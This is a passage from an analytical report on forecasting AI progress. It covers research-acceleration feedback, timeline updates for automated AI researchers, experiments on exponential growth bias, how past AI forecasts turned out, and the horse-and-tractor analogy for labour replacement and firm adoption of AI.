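That would be enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up ideas faster, so the amount of labour has to keep growing faster than before to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the necessary speed-up after several months would be tenfold. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from their internal models at about twelvefold.

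The agreement between the two figures, ten and twelve, is encouraging but weak evidence, since Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) discusses a coding study in which METR found that AI made people's work only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

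A twelvefold speed-up wouldn't settle whether G has passed 1, either. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, G reaches 1 if a gain of 16 ECI points multiplies research effort by almost 12. But Anthropic's internal models have probably gained more than 16 points, so the required multiple is probably higher. And if labour and experimental compute matter equally, twelve times the labour raises research effort only about 3.5-fold.

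### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts twice in the second half of 2026. Its main model had used METR's time horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged two large weaknesses in that approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. People also strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend in horizons should be as effective compute grows, and these different assumptions can lead to vastly different predictions.

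They therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the extra speed, the speed-up minus 1, grows exponentially. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up in August, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and a twentyfold speed-up for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

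This method avoids the dispute over horizons but depends on other uncertain numbers. If the current speed-up is 1.2-fold, near the top of METR's measured range, the date moves to May 2029. If it is fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date is September 2027. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland each weighted the methods in their own way and arrived at median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, respectively. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

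METR's assessment changed all of their estimates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is what we get by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November. That estimate put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

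All the authors now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their rough definition, this happens when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

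| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Recent pace of improvement in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

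The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are far from independent. Most extend recent data from one company, and several use its employees' estimates. The earliest date comes from a model that had assigned the current speed-up a very low probability. Keeping only the runs that match the speed-up selects the ones with the fastest feedback. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because of a mistake in its structure, this selection won't correct that mistake.

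Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted arrival moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months could mean that feedback is getting stronger, or that a loop with a G of about 0.4 is quickly approaching its long-run speed-up of 1.7 and will then level off.

### What could hold the feedback back

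In a note on their paper for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they find none overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ege Erdil, who has long studied AI trends, is more sceptical that one will come soon. Cunningham and colleagues cite work co-written by Erdil, which estimated that past research on software and AI algorithms fell short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration without additional feedback. This shows that AI's help would have to be strong for acceleration to sustain itself, but it leaves open whether that help could be strong enough.

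Data may be one bottleneck, as Erdil and others have argued. A company can run a million AI researchers and still lack good examples of the skills it wants to teach. Some apparent progress in algorithms has come from better data, and filtering existing text is largely a one-time gain. However, AI could help create new problems to train on. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that data bottlenecks would not stop the feedback.

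Compute for experiments is harder to replace with clever software. If AI researchers think ten times as fast but share the same chips, they may spend most of their time waiting for results. They could choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but it is unclear how much this would help. Whitfill and a co-author tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, so would a large increase in AI labour.

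Small experiments may also miss the most useful ideas. According to Forethought, two important advances help only at large scale: the transformer design behind today's language models, and the "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a network for each input. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they got too far ahead of training compute. Automated research could then produce a burst of progress, but the next burst would require more chips.

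AI may also improve some parts of the training process much more than others. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making that step a hundred times as efficient raises the total to 1.98, and no further improvement to that step can raise it past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". During the spurt, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration can be met, so G can be above 1 today and below 1 a year later.

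METR did not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is reassuring about the near future of the trend but less so about the more distant future. Speeding up one part of the work makes the remaining parts scarcer, and a bottleneck may appear only then.

Believers and sceptics nevertheless differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that, in a debate in late November, Erdil put the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Both agreed that even the lower probability is high enough that governments need a plan.

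## How well people and trend lines have predicted fast growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people extend growing series of numbers, and several AI forecasts from 2024 and 2025 have now reached their target dates. It is too early to score Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts of superintelligence.

### Extending a series by intuition

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five consecutive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some participants guessed the index five years later, and others guessed when it would reach a given level. The numbers are rounded powers of e, so the index grows about 2.7-fold a year and should reach about 22,000 in five more years. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the experiment 90% of participants guessed less than half the right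 value, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth of it. Participants did no better when they guessed year by year or saw the index as a curve.

Psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria described it with a simple model, which Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as if the factor were

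α · e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is their general willingness to give large numbers, which is usually close to 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

The pollution index doubles every 8.3 months. With α at 1, someone who sees the numbers extends it at a fifth of its growth rate, as if it doubled every three and a half years, and predicts 403. Someone who sees the graph extends it as if it doubled every 17 years and predicts 181. Both predictions are below the 613 that a straight line through the last two values would reach.

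Teichman and Zamir also mention two criticisms that Hanjo Hamann made of the 1975 experiment. The numbers don't form an exact exponential series, and air pollution need not grow exponentially. The inexact series can't explain much of the underestimation, since even the smallest ratio between neighbouring values, 2.3, would take the index past 10,000. The second criticism is more serious, because a participant who expected pollution to level off had a sensible reason for a low guess. Later experiments with compound interest avoided this problem and found the same bias.

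How the data are presented makes a large difference to people's forecasts. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students series that fell instead of rising. Reversed, the pollution index would start at 22,026, fall to 403 in four years and reach 3 five years later. The best quarter of the students came close to the correct extrapolations, and the typical β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students three, five or seven values covering the same rise. Those who saw only 3, 20 and 148 gave forecasts about three times as high as those who also saw the values in between. They were no more sensitive to the growth rate, but the big jumps made them more willing to give a high forecast. If AI charts work the same way, a chart with a dot for every minor release may make the trend look slower than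 one with only the major models.

People also predict exponential growth better when they are given a doubling time instead of a growth rate, even though growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an online experiment from March 2020 in which 111 Swiss students were told an epidemic's doubling time and 116 were told its daily growth rate. The true answer was about 1 million cases. The median guess was 256,000 with doubling times, which is two doublings too low, and 15,000 with daily rates, which is six doublings too low.

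Other remedies have helped less. According to Teichman and Zamir, raising the reward for accuracy from $15 to $75 had no effect, and access to calculators and spreadsheets didn't remove the bias. Advanced economics students did better than other students but still guessed too low. In one study, about a third of participants ignored compounding and just multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods.

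### Loans, savings and noisy graphs

The bias also appears alongside costly decisions. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total for a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might answer 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. This mistake has more to do with the shrinking debt than with compounding.

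Households with more bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics. They also used financial advice more and benefited more from it. These are correlations, so people who misjudge interest may differ from others in ways the controls missed.

*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) describes an experiment that is closer to reading an AI chart. The researchers asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by naming a number. People extended straight lines accurately but placed noisy exponentials too low with both methods. The results fit a model in which people sometimes mistake an exponential for a quadratic curve, whose doubling time lengthens as it grows.

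That mistake can make forecasts far too low. The quadratic through 3, 20 and 148 continues to 387 and 737, while the exponential continues to about 1,100 and 8,100. Ciccione and colleagues found less bias among people who knew more mathematics, and when graphs used a logarithmic axis or showed smooth curves instead of scattered points.

### Linear and logarithmic axes in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test how the choice of axis affects people's reading of data they cared about. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. The researchers asked them whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and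 12 April. According to the team's summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% answered correctly with the linear axis, but only 41% did with the logarithmic one.

The logarithmic group did worse than chance. Its members probably thought the steeper part of the curve showed the week with more deaths, but it only showed the week with the higher growth rate. The gap was even wider for an invented disease, where the regressions imply that about 92% were right on the linear axis and 10% on the logarithmic one. Both questions ask about amounts, though, which a linear axis shows directly. The logarithmic axis would have had the advantage if the question had been whether deaths were doubling faster or more slowly than before.

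Participants also predicted total deaths one week ahead, and both groups guessed too high on average. The total rose from 39,014 to 54,256, while the linear group expected 63,429 and the logarithmic group 71,250. So exponential growth bias doesn't make every forecast too low. Deaths were no longer growing at a constant rate, but people who had watched them rise quickly for weeks expected that growth to continue or speed up. Romano and colleagues suggest that the larger numbers on the logarithmic axis may have raised guesses.

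*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that people forecast more accurately with a logarithmic axis than with a linear one. In the study, 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of an invented outbreak and guessed the number of cases on day 30. On a logarithmic axis, the guesses were close to correct for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, and too low for faster ones. The worst underestimates came from linear charts whose vertical axis ran to 10,000 instead of 1,000, which squeezed the early growth towards the bottom. Changing the range made no such difference on the logarithmic axis.

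The two results are compatible. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic axes to their volunteers beforehand and used curves that stayed fairly close to exponential, so extending a nearly straight line worked well. Romano and colleagues used real death counts from a period when growth was slowing.

Findings also differ on whether the choice of axis changes opinions. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* reports that people who saw logarithmic graphs considered COVID-19 less dangerous and supported policies against it less. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, found no effect among 2,500 Canadians on support for confinement or on when they expected to return to work. A group that saw no graph gave much the same answers. More than half of the participants had already chosen the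 highest level of support, which left little room for a graph to raise it.

Romano and colleagues' tables give weak support for their claim that the axis changed policy preferences. When they compared the two groups directly, they found no difference significant at the 5% level in worry about the health crisis or in views on business closures, masks or a tax to pay for masks. Significant differences emerged only after they controlled for other answers, including whether each person had understood the graph. Because the axis strongly affected understanding, such controls can distort a comparison that random assignment had made fair. Their results are therefore closer to those of Sevi and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest.

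These experiments on chart axes all used disease data or abstract data. Readers may respond differently to AI charts, because everyone knows what a death is but many readers have no independent sense of what a time horizon of five hours means.

### Why people underestimate a curve and are still startled by it

If people treat straight-line growth as normal, that would explain two errors that seem contradictory. They guess too low in these experiments, but when they see the steep end of an exponential, they think something dramatic has just begun (the "knee of the curve").

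The invented series from earlier in the report doubles every six months and stands at 1,024 in year 5, after gaining 768 during that year. Someone who expects another gain of 768 predicts 1,792 for year 6. The series reaches 4,096, which is 2.3 times the prediction, and this person may well conclude that growth has taken off. If they then expect the latest gain to repeat, they predict 7,168 for year 7. The series reaches 16,384, again 2.3 times the prediction. If they keep predicting this way, the series will exceed their prediction by the same factor every year, although the doubling time never changes.

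People also remember past exponential growth as more linear than it was. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The true curve was flatter at the start and steeper at the end than they remembered, so it would have looked to them as if growth had suddenly accelerated.

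The experiments measured people's low forecasts but not their impression of a sudden break, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, someone can be alarmed by METR's chart and still underestimate the next year's progress.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel Todd joined in August 2025. It includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events).

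| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
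| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

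According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. But if something doubles every four months, a forecast that runs a year ahead of the trend is three doublings, or a factor of eight, too high.

Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

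Unlike most forecasters, the AI Futures Project predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, so a year of actual progress matched about eight months of the scenario. In July 2026 they updated the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. Todd cites a range of 70 to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

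The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but by then Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

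The grade for even a single measure can depend on which forecast it is based on. METR's 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published with the scenario, which they had drawn wrongly. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66% by grouping predictions into categories. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse indicator.

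On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, as Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* recounts. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but had also seen AI agents complete well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months.

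In November METR found horizons of up to 27 hours, much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to the revised one. This doesn't show which forecast was better, because Cotra's 100 hours referred to tasks like those in METR's older set. Still, the decision to move away from 24 hours looks less clearly right now than it did in February.

### A seven-month doubling time put to the test

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. The table extends METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, from that point and compares it with METR's later estimates. It also includes a doubling time of 4.5 months, Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 central estimate for the next doubling of the 80% horizon.

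| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 3.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 5.4 hours | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | 7.2 hours | 22 hours | up to 27 hours |

Predictions from the older trend were too low every time, and that trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months late. Predictions from the shorter doubling time were much closer. METR changed its tasks between the second and third rows and again before the last, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the change in January 2026 was too small to explain February's gap.

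### Whether extrapolation beats intuition

Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed predicted the 80% time horizon more accurately than the long-run trend did, which is some evidence against trusting trend lines over judgement. The horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, so doubling every seven months would bring it to two hours by the end of 2026. Most of the forecasters expected three hours, which was still too low.

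Forecasters have to judge where to start a trend line. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. Anyone who chose the fast trend did well, but people who chose the slow trend were extrapolating too, so the result isn't clear evidence that extrapolation works. The 1960 population formula was also an extrapolation, and it failed despite fitting two thousand years of data.

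Forecasters have also expected too much of a trend. In a survey about AI in 2025, they predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, though they were very unsure, was that no company had run a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. If they were right, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute had paused.

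There was no obvious trend line to extend for the Millennium Prize problems. A benchmark score can rise steadily for years without showing when a model will prove something that no mathematician could. Todd followed the benchmark trends closely but expected solving problems with known answers to be much easier than having new ideas, and partly for that reason gave the event only a 7% chance.

The missed forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all depend on the same few companies and their models. If progress sped up once in 2024 and most forecasters missed it, that one mistake explains many of the misses. Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies, some over several decades, whereas the AI record covers less than two years. If progress slowed in 2027, many of the same cautious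 forecasters would look right.

Most of the people who grade these forecasts have a stake in the result. Todd graded his own forecasts, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and Cotra now works for METR, whose measurements determine how the forecasts score. They have been candid about their failures, so generous grading is probably a smaller problem than their freedom to choose which forecasts to grade and how to combine them. *AI 2027* does far worse in Naam's comparison with tasks from inside OpenAI and Google than it does against METR's tasks.

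The laboratory experiments explain only part of these misses. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had all the information they needed but still got the growth wrong. Professional forecasters can calculate what a doubling time implies, and their main mistake was choosing one that was too long. But Todd admits to also making the kind of error seen in the experiments. At low scores, steady progress on a benchmark multiplies the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

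A fairer contest between people and trend lines would set the rules in advance, for example by extending the last two years of growth on a fixed list of measures and having someone outside the debate do the scoring. Time horizons could provide a clear test within a year. If they start at 27 hours in November 2026, they would reach about 270 hours by November 2027 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 90 hours at the original seven months. To tell the two apart, METR would need many tasks that take people several weeks.

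## How steady growth can bring sudden change

A doubling time measures how fast a quantity grows, but when the growth starts to matter depends on fixed levels outside the curve, such as the size of a pond, the cost of keeping a horse or the skill a job requires. No point on a steady exponential curve is special in itself, but the curve crosses each of these levels on a particular date, and the effects can be abrupt.

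### How much warning a threshold gives

In a French children's riddle, a water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond on day 30. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves one day to act. On day 23 the lily covers less than 1% of the pond, yet an owner who needs a week to clear it would have to start that day.

As with Kurzweil's lake, the size of the pond sets the date of the crisis. If T is the doubling time, the warning we get is

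T · log₂(threshold / level at which we notice)

Going from 1% of a threshold to the threshold itself takes 6.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Warning from 1% | Warning from 10% | Warning from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 80 months | 40 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 46.5 months | 23 months | 7 months |
| 3.6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 3.6 months |

Noticing a trend earlier gives less extra time when growth is fast. Someone who notices it at 0.1% of the threshold instead of 1% gains 40 months if the doubling time is a year, but only 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

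Unlike the pond, an economy has many thresholds, so how suddenly it changes depends on how closely they cluster as well as on the doubling time. Suppose a firm's tasks require AI time horizons spread evenly over ten doublings. With each doubling, AI can do another tenth of the tasks, and at 3.6 months per doubling the whole change takes three years. If all the tasks lay within one doubling, it would take 3.6 months.

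### Engines, horses and chess

*Horses*, a five-minute talk by Andy Jones from the summer of 2025, applies this idea to AI. Jones, one of Anthropic's first researchers, says engines improved steadily for two centuries, by about 20% a decade, doubling every 38 years. Yet he says they became equivalent to horses suddenly: horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, but their number in the United States then fell by 90% between 1930 and 1950.

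The official counts show a slower decline. The table combines data from *Horses and Mules*, in the 1959 farm census, with tractor figures from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
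| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% (1960) |

The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, and by almost 90% between 1920 and 1959. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports declines of 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950 and 57% from 1950 to 1958. The percentage decline sped up, but farms lost between about 550,000 and 670,000 animals a year in all three periods. On a linear axis that is nearly a straight line, and it looks sudden only when set beside two centuries of engine development.

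Jones's description fits much better away from farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite one estimate that the number of horses in cities and other nonfarm places fell from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925.

Even with early engines in use, the number of horses and mules on American farms rose almost sixfold between 1840 and 1920. *Learning more from horse employment history*, a LessWrong essay, explains that steam trains destroyed long-distance coaching but created far more work for horses in carrying goods and people to and from the stations. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one within three years of the railway's arrival, yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled in the second half of the nineteenth century.

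Early tractors also replaced only part of a horse's work. They ploughed well but were too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. Ploughing needed so much power that farmers often kept one or two extra horses for it, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. A tractor that could only plough replaced those extra horses but not the rest of the team. Tractors began to replace horses wholesale after International Harvester released a general-purpose model in 1925. Even in 1940, four fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules.

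The cost of keeping a horse set the final threshold. The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical tractor that is better than a horse at both ploughing and hauling. The horse can still be useful, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul more goods. But once the extra haulage is worth less than the horse's feed and care, the farmer does better without the horse. Hay cost half as much in 1930 as in 1910, which delayed that point but didn't prevent it.

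Jones's second example is chess. Jones says that computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and that a grandmaster who would have won 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. These figures are inconsistent, because at 50 points a year the grandmaster's expected score would have dropped from 90% to 34% in ten years and taken 15 years to reach 10%. The 90% win rate for 2000 is also doubtful, because IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

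If a computer's Elo rating rises by the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a human are multiplied by the same factor each year. To go from winning 10% of games to winning 90%, its odds must double 6.3 times, however long each doubling takes. Steady progress therefore produces a long period in which the human nearly always wins, a fairly short one in which either could win, and then a long period in which the computer nearly always wins.

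The last example comes from Jones's own job. In 2024, Jones and other early employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. Anthropic's model Claude began answering some of them that December, and six months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month, so most of these were questions that nobody had previously asked a colleague. This is a case of rapid replacement, but it involves one task at a company that builds AI, and Jones notes that it was only part of the job.

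### From a short doubling time to social change

The argument that a short doubling time will bring rapid social change needs four premises:

1. The trend continues.
2. The measured quantity tracks useful work.
3. A level that would transform work or society lies within reach.
4. People and firms adopt AI soon after it reaches that level.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. The first depends on compute and feedback. OpenAI and Google have found much shorter horizons on their own tasks, which weakens the second.

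#### A threshold within reach

Early in 2026, Fox calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, then by 2028 AI could complete tasks that take people a week, by 2029 tasks that take a month, and by 2031 tasks that take a year. A one-year horizon may be an important threshold because people can often split larger projects into pieces that take a year or less. Fox suggests that an AI that reached it might be able to do anything a human can in the same field.

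A working year is about 2,000 hours, so METR's latest figure of 27 hours is a little over 1% of that threshold. At METR's latest pace, the remaining 6.2 doublings would take 22 months, and AI would reach the threshold in autumn 2028. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, they would take 43 months, and AI would reach it in summer 2030.

But a job is more than one long task, and its slowest step may keep people busy long after AI has mastered the others. Suppose a company needs six weeks to write a piece of software and four weeks to test it with customers. If AI writes the software ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks instead of ten. Even if AI writes it instantly, the project still takes four weeks, so a longer time horizon can't make it more than 2.5 times as fast unless the trials get shorter too. Truth on the Market's *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for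 the Glue Factory* objects to the horse analogy on related grounds, arguing that the assumption that AI will be a "perfect substitute" for people hides large differences between tasks, industries and workers.

Work that is hard to check has a threshold of its own. Suppose AI completes a task correctly with probability p, and an employee spends a fraction c of the task's normal length checking the result. If the result is wrong, the employee does the task from scratch. The average saving, as a share of the normal time, is

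p − c

At a 50% success rate, AI saves 40% of the time if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, and nothing if checking takes half as long. An AI that saves a programmer hours, because the programmer can check its work by running a test, may save no time for a lawyer who has to reread every source behind a contract. The formula also overstates the saving, because it assumes that the check catches every mistake.

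These are strong reasons to doubt that one number on METR's chart marks a threshold for the whole economy, but weaker reasons to expect a permanent limit. In 1920, tractors couldn't weed corn. Manufacturers solved that problem within a few years, and engineers may remove some of AI's bottlenecks too. Customer trials and courts may be harder to speed up, because they depend on other people's time.

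#### How fast firms adopt AI

Since 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said they had rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

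Over those eleven months, the share of businesses using AI rose 1.4-fold, while METR's longest estimated horizon rose about fivefold, though the estimates used partly different tasks. Because a share can't exceed 100%, the odds (users divided by non-users) are a better measure of growth. The odds doubled about every 16 months, and if that continued, 90% of businesses would use AI in 2033.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rising from about 30% in February to 41% in October. Willison also recalls a September 2025 chart that seemed to show large firms' use of AI falling. The later figures don't suggest a lasting decline, but they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the survey question changed. Comparisons may be disrupted again, because an executive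 order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey from 19 October.

Other measures are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites an index from the spending-management company Ramp, in which more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Measures that count a firm as an adopter after one subscription or one use are a poor guide to how much of its work has changed.

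Effects on employment and output have been small. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no impact on jobs or productivity over three years. When the Census Bureau asked firms about employment between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change from AI, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, 5.4% had reported a change, although only about 5% were using AI. Some of those firms may have stopped using it, since the employment question covered six months and the question about AI use covered two weeks, but the answers are probably also quite noisy.

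*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that AI has had small effects on jobs and productivity. The recent rise in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. Spending on data centres has so far had a larger effect on the economy than the use of AI has, and together with higher software prices it has raised overall inflation.

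Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study updated in August 2026, uses payroll records of millions of Americans and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, and the gap has widened steadily for a year. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Something else could have affected the same occupations, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

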